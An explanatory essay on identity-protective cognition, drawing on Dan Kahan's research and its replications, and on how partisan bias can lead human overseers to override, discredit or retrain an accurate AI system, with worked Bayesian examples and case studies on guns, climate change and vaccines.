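# Identity-protective cognition and the oversight of accurate AI systems

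## What identity-protective cognition is, and how it can distort the oversight of AI

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to weigh evidence by how accepting it would affect one's standing in a group that matters to one's identity. It might distort the oversight of an AI system, meaning the powers people hold to review, reject, correct, change or withdraw what the system produces. In a hypothetical case, a state has banned carrying concealed handguns in public. An official in its justice department belongs to the party that fought the ban, owes the job to that party, and puts the chance that the ban has reduced violent crime at about one in five. The department evaluates policies with an AI system that has correctly answered nine in ten past yes-or-no questions of this kind. When the department asks whether the ban reduced violent crime, the system answers yes. The official reads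 the report, concludes that the system's makers must favour the other party, and files the report away. An official from the party that passed the ban could dismiss an answer of no in the same way.

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, defines identity-protective cognition in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017) as the tendency of people from different cultural groups to "selectively credit and dismiss evidence" in patterns that match the beliefs prevailing in their own group. In an earlier paper, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues used the idea to explain why white men in the United States fear many hazards less than women and minorities do. Their study of 1,800 people traced the gap to white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who were especially sceptical when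 critics called an activity central to their own social roles dangerous. They wrote that women, African Americans and white men with egalitarian values also face threats to their identities, and that these threats affect their judgments of risk too.

Identity protection is one form of motivated reasoning, the wider tendency to judge evidence by some goal other than finding the truth. Other such goals include thinking well of oneself and excusing one's selfish behaviour. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes the process as unconscious. The official in the example sincerely thinks the report is weak. Someone who privately accepts a finding and suppresses it because their party will hate it is being dishonest, which is a different problem and calls for different remedies.

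### Why it can be rational for a citizen, and why an official lacks that excuse

An ordinary citizen can have good reason to protect her identity even when doing so makes her beliefs less accurate. Kahan (2018), in *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, gives the example of climate change. One person's beliefs have no effect on the climate because she is only one of millions of consumers and voters, so getting the science wrong harms neither her nor anyone she cares about. But openly taking a side her friends reject could break ties she depends on for company and material help. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, add that she could also lose her peers' trust, her good name in the community and even economic opportunities.

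The argument applies only where a factual belief has become a sign of which side a person is on, which Kahan and his co-authors think is rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and people of every outlook mostly follow the best evidence on such questions. But Kahan and his co-authors think skill in reasoning offers no protection when a belief does signal a person's side. Clever partisans have the same incentive as others to agree with their group, and they are better at finding reasons for what it already believes.

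Reasoning that benefits each person individually can badly harm the group as a whole. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, calls this a "tragedy of the science communication commons", after the common pasture that herders ruin by each grazing as many animals as they can. When citizens all protect their standing at once, they are slower to agree on the facts they need for sound policy. No single citizen can fix this by reasoning differently, so no one has a reason to change how they reason.

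The defence assumes that the believer's mistake changes nothing, which is false for the official in the justice department. If the official shelves the report, the legislature may repeal a ban that was preventing assaults, and most of the harm would fall on other people. The official also has the citizen's motive to conform, probably in a stronger form, because a party appointee who endorses the other side's gun law may lose a job as well as some friends.

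Kahan allows that people reason differently in roles where being wrong would frustrate their own aims, as when they invest money, practise a profession or look after a child's health. He reports an experiment in which judges and lawyers interpreted ambiguous statutes, with the facts varied to provoke partisan readings. Members of the public and law students split along cultural lines, but the judges and lawyers did not. On the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, however, the same judges and lawyers divided much as the public did. Their training protected them only within their own field. This is a bad sign for an overseer who must judge an AI system's findings on many subjects, most of them outside the overseer's training.

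### How much weight a finding deserves

To call the official's reaction a distortion, one needs a standard for how far the report ought to have moved a reader. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supplies it from two quantities. The prior is how probable the reader thought the claim was before seeing the new evidence, and it enters the calculation as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it measures the weight the evidence deserves. The reader multiplies them:

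prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The official began at 20%, which is 20 chances for the claim against 80 chances against it, or odds of 0.25 to 1. Suppose that the system is right 90% of the time whichever way the truth lies. If the ban did reduce violent crime, the chance of a yes is 90%. If the ban did not, the system gives a yes only when it errs, which is 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9, and so:

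0.25 × 9 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%. An official who gave the report its proper weight would go from thinking that the ban had probably failed to thinking that it had probably worked. The official who files the report away stays at 20%, because ignoring the report amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, as though a yes were equally likely whether the ban worked or not.

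The likelihood ratio of 9 holds only if the system is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no. A system that leans toward yes might be right 90% of the time when the true answer is yes but only 60% when it is no. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 40, or 2.25, and the official should move only to 36%. Suspecting a slant is therefore a good reason to discount a system's findings if there is evidence for it, and the discount should match the size of the slant. The official in the example had no such evidence and began to suspect a slant when the system gave an unwelcome answer.

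Bayes' theorem describes how to update a belief using a likelihood ratio, but not how to determine that ratio. Kahan distinguishes three ways that readers do so. A truth-seeking reader bases the ratio on evidence of accuracy that is independent of the reader's existing beliefs, such as an AI system's record and the quality of its data. In confirmation bias, the reader bases the ratio on those existing beliefs. For example, a reader who is fairly sure that a ban failed infers that an AI system with the opposite answer must be unreliable. Kahan gives the example of a man who doubts human-caused climate change and decides, on seeing a report from the US National Academy of Sciences, that its members cannot know much about climate. In identity-protective cognition, the reader judges the strength of the evidence by how accepting it would affect the reader's place in a group.

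Kahan describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues presented members of the public with highly credentialed scientists and asked whether each was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Each scientist's qualifications stayed the same, but half the participants were told that he considered the risk high and half that he considered it low. Participants tended to call him an expert when his position matched the one common among people with their own cultural outlook. An AI system's test results and record are also qualifications of a kind, and a reader can dismiss them just as easily.

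Confirmation bias and identity protection are hard to tell apart, because a loyal party member usually has both a partisan prior and a partisan sense of what counts as good evidence. Kahan argues that loyalty causes both, so the prior only appears to determine how people judge the evidence. Researchers can test this by changing what a finding means for a group without changing its members' priors. In one study, people who favoured free markets rated evidence of global warming as much stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that might spare business new limits on emissions. People suspicious of markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits. If prior beliefs had determined how people judged the evidence, what they read beforehand should have made no difference. The official, too,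 might find the crime report more persuasive if it came with a conclusion that the party could welcome.

A reader who does not change their mind after seeing good evidence is not necessarily biased. Kahan illustrates this with six imaginary people, three Democrats and three Republicans, who all read a study of climate change that deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 33% to 60% and so changes sides. Rita, a Republican who began at 1%, gives the study the same weight and ends at 3%, still convinced that humans are not responsible. Ron and Rose, the other two Republicans, had already taken the study into account, so they rightly give it a ratio of 1 when they read it again. A pollster would find that the share of Democrats who accept human-caused warming had risen from two in three to three in three, while the Republican share had stayed at one in three. The parties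 have moved apart although nobody has reasoned badly. The official could likewise be reasoning well if the system's report only restated a crime study that the official had already considered in arriving at 20%.

### Override, discredit, retrain

If the official does give the finding too little weight, the harm depends on what the official, or the official's party, can do about it. The mildest possibility is an override, in which a reviewer replaces an AI finding with another judgment. Anyone who must sign off on a decision can do this, whether a caseworker, a judge or a head of department. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives some reason to worry about how people use this power even without party loyalty. It reviews studies in which people typically made the wrong choices about when and how to depart from an algorithm's advice, and reports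 that American judges often depart from such advice, usually for the worse. Still, an override affects one decision at a time. As long as the department keeps both the finding and the judgment that replaced it, a superior or a court can compare them and reverse the official, unless the decision is irreversible.

Discrediting a system means lowering trust in it as a source, whatever the merits of a given finding. It requires an audience but no formal power over the system, so party leaders and commentators can do it more effectively than the official can. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) note in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that both sides in the United States are already doing this. President Trump has called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have warned that AI systems reproduce human prejudices about race and sex. Both complaints have research behind them,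 which is part of why they are effective. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against an economic misconception that each participant held. A short warning beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. It also lowered support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy, so a charge against one product can weaken the case for officials consulting AI at all.

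Lost trust is harder to repair than a single decision. The official's superior can reopen a file, but nobody can order the public to believe a system again. A correction has to reach the people who heard the charge and come from someone they will listen to. Until then, they may ignore the system's correct findings along with its mistaken ones.

Retraining, in a broad sense, covers any change to what a system produces, whether through new training, sources, filters or instructions. The instructions may be in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot and users usually do not see. Developers have the most power to make these changes. Operators who build services on a developer's model have some, and governments can press for changes through their laws and purchasing. In the invented case, the governor's office might tell the supplier that it will let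 the contract lapse unless the system stops relying on certain criminologists.

Such a change can have wide effects because a few models underlie services in health care, finance, education and other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it. Outsiders have difficulty noticing such changes because companies usually disclose little about their training data. An operator can delete a bad instruction within minutes of its discovery, but a developer who has altered a model by training must return to an earlier version or train again, which may disrupt services built on the altered model.

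Retraining also destroys the evidence of a dispute. When an official overrides the system, the file records the system's yes and the official's no, and an auditor can ask which answer was right. Once the supplier has retrained the system to answer no, an auditor sees only agreement, unless someone kept the earlier answers.

### When a rejection is an instance of the threat

A person who rejects an AI finding may be biased, mistaken or right. The rejection is an example of identity-protective cognition distorting oversight only if the system was right and the person rejected the finding because of their identity rather than the evidence.

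If the system was wrong, the reviewer who rejected its finding did what oversight is meant to do. This holds even if the reviewer acted out of party loyalty and was right by luck, although such luck is not reliable. A system with a good record can still be wrong in a particular case. The system in the example errs one time in ten, and an official who gave its answer full weight would still face a 31% chance that the ban had not reduced violent crime. Anyone who accuses the official of bias must first establish, by a check independent of both parties, that the ban worked.

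Overriding an accurate system is identity-protective only if people do it to protect their standing in a group. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as an error made under extreme stress, and gives no reason to think the crew was protecting its standing in a group.

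Kahn and her co-authors also ran an experiment with no political stakes. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They classed 45% of the public's trials with the algorithm, and 44% of the cadets', as rejections of correct advice. Those figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted any failure to switch as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests that they included people who had agreed with the algorithm from the start. Cadets were also about as reluctant to switch when the advice came from a human. Even so, people do stick to a first answer against good advice for reasons unrelated to politics, and a count of rejected findings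 will include those cases as well as partisan ones.

Accusations of bias need the same scrutiny. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, Kahan recalled a dissent by the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia in a case about overcrowded prisons in California. Scalia had dismissed a lower court's findings of fact as the product of its policy preferences, which Kahan found demoralising. Klein regards Scalia as an identity protector and points to his preference for conservative newspapers. But a judge with partisan reading habits may be right that another court let its preferences shape its findings. To establish that Scalia was protecting his identity, one would have to show that the lower court's findings were sound and that he would have accepted findings of the same quality had they favoured the other side. The official's suspicion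 that the AI system is partisan should be examined in the same way.

An overseer can also make the opposite error, automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is wrong. Reducing one error does not necessarily increase or reduce the other, although *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats them as opposing tendencies. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public, but were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

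## How strong the effect is, and what the experiments leave in doubt

Members of the public misjudge evidence somewhat more often when it goes against their political side than when it suits them. The best estimate of the difference, from a large US survey experiment, is about nine percentage points. Earlier experiments suggested a larger effect that grows with reasoning skill, but most later researchers have failed to reproduce the link with skill.

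### The death-penalty experiment

Much of this research grew out of *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which reported an experiment on 48 Stanford students. Half supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Each student read about two made-up studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so a comparison of neighbouring states supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better research, by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents preferred the other study by 1.8 points.

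Students who supported the death penalty also said the reading had made them favour it more, and opponents said it had made them favour it less. These shifts were small when the students had seen only the results, and both groups said that each study had moved them towards its conclusion, though the one they agreed with had moved them more. The reported shifts more than doubled once the students had read about the methods and criticisms, which apparently gave them material for objections. They now said that even the study they disagreed with had moved them towards their own side.

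Later experiments confirm that people are more critical of arguments they dislike. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge) found a similar bias in how people rated arguments about gun control and affirmative action.

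There is less support for the claim that mixed evidence drives people apart. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people and got much the same answers. But every student in the original experiment had read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to read different numbers of studies for and against deterrence. These participants moved towards the evidence they read, whichever side they had started on. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each study in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that mixed evidence sometimes turns moderates into extremists, but not often.

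A reader can therefore call a report shoddy and still shift a little towards its conclusion. An overseer who only asks people what they think of an AI system's report may underestimate how much the report has influenced them.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

Ratings of quality are partly a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to say who has gone wrong. Kahan and colleagues avoided the difficulty by setting a problem with a right answer. In one version, participants read that researchers had compared cities that banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that did not, and had counted how many saw crime rise or fall in the following year. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, who later ran the experiment again, give the figures:

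| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely than the others to see crime fall, or more likely to see it rise. The largest number, 223, is about three times the 75 beside it and twice the 107 below it. Both comparisons suggest that bans increase crime, and both are misleading. The first ignores the cities without a ban, where crime also mostly rose. The second overlooks the fact that the table contains more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one. To answer correctly, one has to work out the share of each kind of city in which crime fell:

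With a ban: 75 ÷ (223 + 75) = 25%

Without a ban: 21 ÷ (107 + 21) = 16%

Crime fell more often in cities with a ban, so the figures supported the ban. In another version, Kahan and colleagues swapped the two column headings but kept the numbers the same. A hasty reader would conclude from this version that the ban reduced crime, although the proportions showed the opposite. Two other versions used the same numbers to describe a cream for skin rashes, a subject on which no political party has a position.

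Of the 1,111 American adults who attempted the problem, 59% chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Kahan and colleagues had also used nine questions to test the participants' numeracy, meaning their ability and readiness to reason with numbers. When the problem was about skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. Three quarters of the people who got at least seven of the nine questions right also read the skin-cream table correctly.

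Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model of their results to estimate how well people with clear political leanings would read the gun-ban figures. Among people with seven right answers on the numeracy test, those whose side the figures favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to read them correctly than those on the other side. Among people with three right answers, the gap was 25 points.

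Kahan and colleagues explain the wider gap by arguing that numerate people use their skill selectively. Like everyone else, numerate people settled for the hasty answer when it suited them, but when it threatened their side, they did the division and found the answer they preferred. When the correct answer fitted their group's position, high numeracy made conservatives 21 percentage points more likely to be right and liberals 32 points more likely. When the correct answer contradicted that position, high numeracy did not clearly help either side.

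The original evidence that more numerate people make more partisan judgments was not strong. The partisan gap was 20 points wider among them than among less numerate people, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points. If the effect were general, an overseer who recruited cleverer reviewers would get more partisan judgments.

### Whether ability makes the bias worse

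Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested the claim more strictly in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Kahan and a co-author had suggested that some replications failed because they used small groups of volunteers unlike the general public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the first experiment, from a panel drawn at random from the American population. They confirmed beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough, and published their analysis plan in advance. Each participant read a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same numbers as before.

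People answered correctly 9.3 percentage points more often when the result suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and numeracy helped about equally whether or not the result was congenial. This varied little across the five topics. On gun control, the original subject, the pattern leaned in the opposite direction to the original finding. People in the lower half for numeracy were correct 19 points more often when the result was congenial, compared with only 2 points for people in the upper half, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

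This is good reason to drop the claim that ability makes the bias worse, but ability did not remove the bias either. An overseer who replaces less numerate reviewers with more numerate ones should see fewer mistakes about both congenial and uncongenial findings, but the gap between the two error rates may be as wide as before.

The 9.3-point gap is also much smaller than the gaps of 25 and 45 points in the first experiment, but they are not directly comparable because the earlier figures are predictions for people whose politics lay well to one side of the average, while the later one is an average across the sample. An overseer whose public is mostly committed partisans should expect a gap wider than nine points.

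Other replications mostly agree about ability but differ on the size of the political effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave 746 people, most of them British, tables about skin cream or about whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalisation. They found a political effect on the immigration tables but no sign that it was greater among more numerate people. They had planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford that many, so they may have missed a modest difference. They also list replications that reproduced the original pattern, including one on climate change with 504 Australians. By contrast, a replication by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 participants, cited by Yu and Opfer, found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

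A Swedish experiment on the consequences of taking in refugees produced one of the larger political effects. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), 69.3% of participants answered correctly when the conclusion suited their beliefs, against 50.5% when it did not. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no political effect. Its American participants read tables in October 2020 about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19, and Democrats and Republicans interpreted them equally well. Nine points is a reasonable starting figure for American party disputes, but an overseer cannot assume that every disputed subject will produce an effect of that size.

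### Prior beliefs and trust in the source

The COVID-19 experiment also included a table about dry coughs, a topic on which the parties did not disagree. When the figures showed that coughs were more common in COVID-19 than in influenza, 84% of participants read them correctly. When Maguire and colleagues swapped the headings so that the same numbers showed the reverse, 91% got the answer wrong. Almost everyone seems to have based their answer on what they already believed about the disease.

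This affects all of this research, because members of opposing parties usually hold different factual beliefs before an experiment begins. They may treat new evidence differently because of those beliefs, not because they care about their standing in a group. Their beliefs may even move further apart when they treat the evidence identically. In Kahan's climate example, all six readers gave the study the same likelihood ratio when they first read it, yet the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 38 points to 55.

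Different priors alone cannot move two groups in opposite directions, because if everyone gives a piece of evidence the same likelihood ratio, everyone whose belief changes will move the same way. But Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that unbiased evaluation of evidence is consistent with polarization of the kind Lord, Ross and Lepper described. This might happen because someone with solid independent grounds for a belief may reasonably take a contrary result as a sign that the study is flawed. If people on both sides do this with a balanced pair of studies, both sides will end up more certain than they began.

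Trust in the source can have a similar effect. Suppose two people each think there is an even chance that a gun ban reduced crime, and a research institute then reports that it did. One thinks the institute is right nine times in ten, and so becomes 90% confident that the ban reduced crime. The other thinks it is right six times in ten, and becomes only 60% confident. They are now 30 points apart, though each has reasoned correctly from their view of the institute. Showing that the second person is biased would require evidence that their low opinion of the institute is unfounded, or that it improves when the institute reports a result they like.

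The table experiments largely avoid both problems. Participants only had to say what the figures showed, so someone who is certain that gun bans fail, or who thinks the researchers are frauds, should give the same answer as anyone else. A wrong answer is therefore a mistake, whatever the person's prior beliefs. Those beliefs may still explain the mistake, because a person who sees the expected answer at first glance has less reason to check it.

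Tappin and Rand, with their colleague Gordon Pennycook, had earlier objected to the claims about numeracy, arguing that numerate people might be deferring to their factual beliefs rather than to their political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore measured those beliefs too. Participants were about 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched their prior belief. After allowing for this, they were still about 8 points more likely to be right when it matched their politics. Belief and identity seem to have separate effects, but since survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, some of the 8 points may be due to belief.

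Yu and Opfer, by contrast, found in an experiment on 1,000 Americans that numeracy did not widen the gap between the political camps. It improved accuracy when the data agreed with a participant's earlier opinion but not when the data contradicted it, and the same was true of the skin-cream tables. That looks more like attachment to one's own opinion than loyalty to a group. But politics only weakly predicted views on gun control in their sample, so it was a poor guide to which result a participant would welcome. They also recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Kahan considers its workers too unlike the general public for this kind of research, partly because conservatives who choose such work may be unusual.

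Experiments like the geoengineering study, which change only what the evidence means for a group, better separate identity from prior belief. In another that Kahan describes, everyone watched the same film of a protest, but some viewers believed the demonstrators opposed abortion and others believed they were campaigning for gay rights. People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, and the groups switched positions when the supposed cause changed. None of the viewers had seen evidence about this protest before, but they may have had expectations about how each kind of protester behaves, so even this design does not entirely rule out the influence of prior beliefs. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list among the field's open questions how to distinguish motivated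 reasoning from other causes of bias.

The answer matters in practice to an overseer. People who are relying on an old belief may change their minds when they receive clear evidence and pay some attention to it, as Maguire and colleagues hope, but people who are protecting their place in a group have a motive to resist even clear evidence.

### From a table of figures to an AI system's report

The nine-point gap measures how often people misread a difficult table, not how often they would reject an AI system's finding. A system can do the arithmetic itself and state its conclusion in a sentence, and work by Gustafsson and colleagues suggests that this could reduce the bias. They gave participants in Britain a table like the one on guns and asked whether it showed that allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. Participants did better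 when the right answer suited their ideology. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly. In a second experiment, the bias shrank substantially when the table included the percentages.

Easier figures do not always reduce the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Baker and colleagues chose numbers that made the difference between the two groups more obvious. More people got the answer right, but the bias hardly changed. Yu and Opfer had a similar result when they drew the data as coloured lines. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and by about as much on political subjects as on neutral ones. Perhaps the bias shrinks only when a reader has almost no calculation left to do.

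Readers may also resist a plain statement in a way the table experiments were not designed to detect. They may understand that, according to the system, the ban succeeded, and still call the system untrustworthy. The students who read about the death penalty did something similar when they marked down the study that contradicted their views. Readers could therefore misread an AI system's report less often than a table but dismiss it more often, and the nine-point figure cannot show which effect would be larger.

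Participants in these experiments also had little reason to be careful, because they received a small payment whatever they answered and nothing depended on whether they were right. They resemble a member of the public glancing at a news story about an AI system's findings more than a reviewer with the power to override the system. Experiments on politicians, civil servants and judges are a better guide to how such reviewers behave.

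### Left and right

Researchers have found this bias on both sides of politics. In the motivated numeracy experiment, liberals and conservatives both did better with figures that favoured their side. Connor and colleagues report that a study by Washburn and Skitka found the same among 1,347 people, on subjects including health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. In Connor and colleagues' European experiment, people with egalitarian views were generally right more often, but their accuracy fell when the figures showed that a stricter border policy had worked. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) cites further studies in which conservatives and liberals both disliked having their outlook challenged and enjoyed information that agreed with it.

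It is much harder to establish whether the two sides are equally biased, because the test materials may not be equally difficult for both. In the gun-control experiment, people were 26 points more likely to answer correctly, regardless of politics, when the figures showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants of all outlooks expected a ban to fail. If each side also had an identical bias of 30 points, conservatives would do about 56 points better with figures that supported their views than with figures that contradicted them, because the general expectation would add to their bias. For liberals the two effects would work against each other, so they would do only about 4 points better. Someone who compared 56 with 4 would wrongly conclude that conservatives were far more biased. On a subject where most people expected the liberal answer, the same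 mistake would make liberals look more biased.

Two parties can be equally prone to the bias and still make different numbers of mistakes. Suppose an accurate AI system issues 100 findings on disputed questions, 80 uncongenial to one party and 20 to the other. If people in both parties are nine percentage points more likely to reject an uncongenial finding than a congenial one, the bias will add about seven wrongful rejections in the first party and two in the second. An overseer who only counted rejections would think the first party more biased, but the difference would come from the number of uncongenial findings each party received. To judge fairly, the overseer would have to compare how often each party rejects uncongenial findings with how often it rejects congenial ones of similar quality and difficulty.

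## Judging which findings people will resist: climate, vaccines and nuclear power

Most facts never divide people by group, so most of an AI system's findings will probably cause no partisan conflict. An overseer has to identify the few that might, preferably before release, because a factual claim is hard to make neutral again once it has become a sign of group loyalty. Three American disputes, over climate change, vaccines and nuclear power, show what to look for.

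People can check only a little of the science they rely on. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, argue that people instead become good at judging who knows what. They mainly judge people who share their values, whom they trust and understand. This usually works well, because most groups include some members who know about medicine or engineering, and informed people of all outlooks generally agree.

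This way of learning fails when people start to see a factual claim as belonging to one side. Friends then pass on what their side believes, and anyone who disagrees risks looking disloyal. Kahan and Landrum cite research suggesting that no risk inevitably divides people, and that the risks that do vary greatly between places and periods. An overseer therefore has to consider who already supports a claim and how the public will first hear of it, as well as its subject.

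### Climate change

A common explanation for the dispute over climate change is that the public knows too little science. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, a survey of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered eight questions on basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and fourteen on arithmetic and probability. The researchers also asked about participants' values, and compared hierarchical individualists, who accept clear social ranks and want government to leave people alone, with egalitarian communitarians, who want less inequality and think society should do more to meet people's needs.

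People who knew more science worried very slightly less about the climate, whereas they would have worried more if ignorance were the cause of low concern. Values made a far bigger difference. Hierarchical individualists gave an average rating of 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians gave 7.4. The gap was also wider among people who did well on the science and number questions. In the researchers' model, it is about 4.7 points among people with fairly low scores and about 5.6 points among people with fairly high ones.

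The widening is weak evidence that knowledge drives people apart. People who follow politics closely may both know more science and hold firmer views, and a survey cannot separate the effect of knowing science from that of following politics. Allowing for the widening also let the researchers explain only about one percentage point more of the variation in ratings. In later experiments, most researchers have not found that numeracy increases bias. But knowledge did not bring the groups together either, so an overseer cannot expect a clearer explanation of the science to end a dispute of this kind.

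Party labels alone would not have shown the full division. The average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic. Yet they disagreed about climate change more than party and ideology alone would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. Kahan and colleagues suggest that co-workers might shun an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. When judging who might resist a finding, an overseer can ask who would lose friends by repeating it.

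People also disagree about who the experts are, which makes it harder to settle such disputes by asking them. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), which reports the experiment mentioned earlier about highly credentialed scientists. About 1,500 Americans read extracts presented as coming from books by scientists. The scientists were invented, and each was described as having a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences.

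When the climate scientist described global warming as a serious and well-established risk, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert. When he described the evidence as unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to call him one. The groups also split over the scientists who wrote about nuclear waste and guns. Someone who judges scientists this way will come to think that most experts agree with his own side, whether he does so because of prior beliefs or group loyalty. An overseer who announces that an AI system's finding matches expert opinion may therefore persuade only people who already thought it did.

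Climate findings also suggest remedies, and some people dislike the remedies more than the science, as free-market supporters did in the geoengineering study described earlier. An overseer should therefore consider both how a finding is worded and what policy readers will assume follows from it.

### Two vaccines with different receptions

The human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and the hepatitis B virus, which causes liver cancer, both spread through sex, and vaccines exist against both. In the 1990s American states began requiring schoolchildren to have the hepatitis B vaccine, with little argument. After the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, dozens of states considered a similar requirement, and legislators in all but one of them rejected it. Kahan and Landrum blame how the manufacturer, Merck, introduced the vaccine.

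The hepatitis B vaccine reached the public through routine administrative decisions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended it for both boys and girls. State health boards then added it to the list of vaccines that schools require, using powers that legislatures had given them long before. Interest groups had little influence over these boards, so they had little reason to start a public fight. Most parents probably learned about the vaccine from their children's doctors.

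Merck instead asked for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious disease. It based its case for speed on cervical cancer, so the first approval covered only women and girls. Journalists could then report on a vaccine for schoolgirls against a sexually transmitted infection, and some wrote about promiscuity. Merck then paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group likely to alarm religious conservatives because it was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.

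Merck also gave money to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with those conservatives. In 2007 Perry ordered that Texas girls have the vaccine before enrolling in school. Reporters discovered the donations, the legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its campaign. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, attributes the haste to Merck's wish to dominate the market before a rival won approval for its own HPV vaccine. He thinks ordinary review would have led to approval for both sexes about three years later. Religious groups had not opposed approval, and had promised to accept it if states did not make the vaccine compulsory.

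Kahan notes that about 90% of children were still receiving the hepatitis B vaccine while states argued over the HPV vaccine. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV course. These figures exaggerate the effect of the dispute, because most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school but not the HPV vaccine, which regulators did not approve for boys until 2009. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, so parents could consider that vaccine without thinking about their children's sex lives. How the vaccines were introduced probably mattered, but comparing two vaccines cannot show how much.

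An experiment from 2007 gives better evidence that people respond to signs of group conflict. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) divided 1,538 American adults into three groups. The first gave their opinions of the vaccine without reading arguments. The second did so after reading an argument for vaccinating all girls and one against it. The third read the same arguments, each with a photograph of its supposed author and a list of his books. One invented professor had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another had written *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers matched professors to arguments at random.

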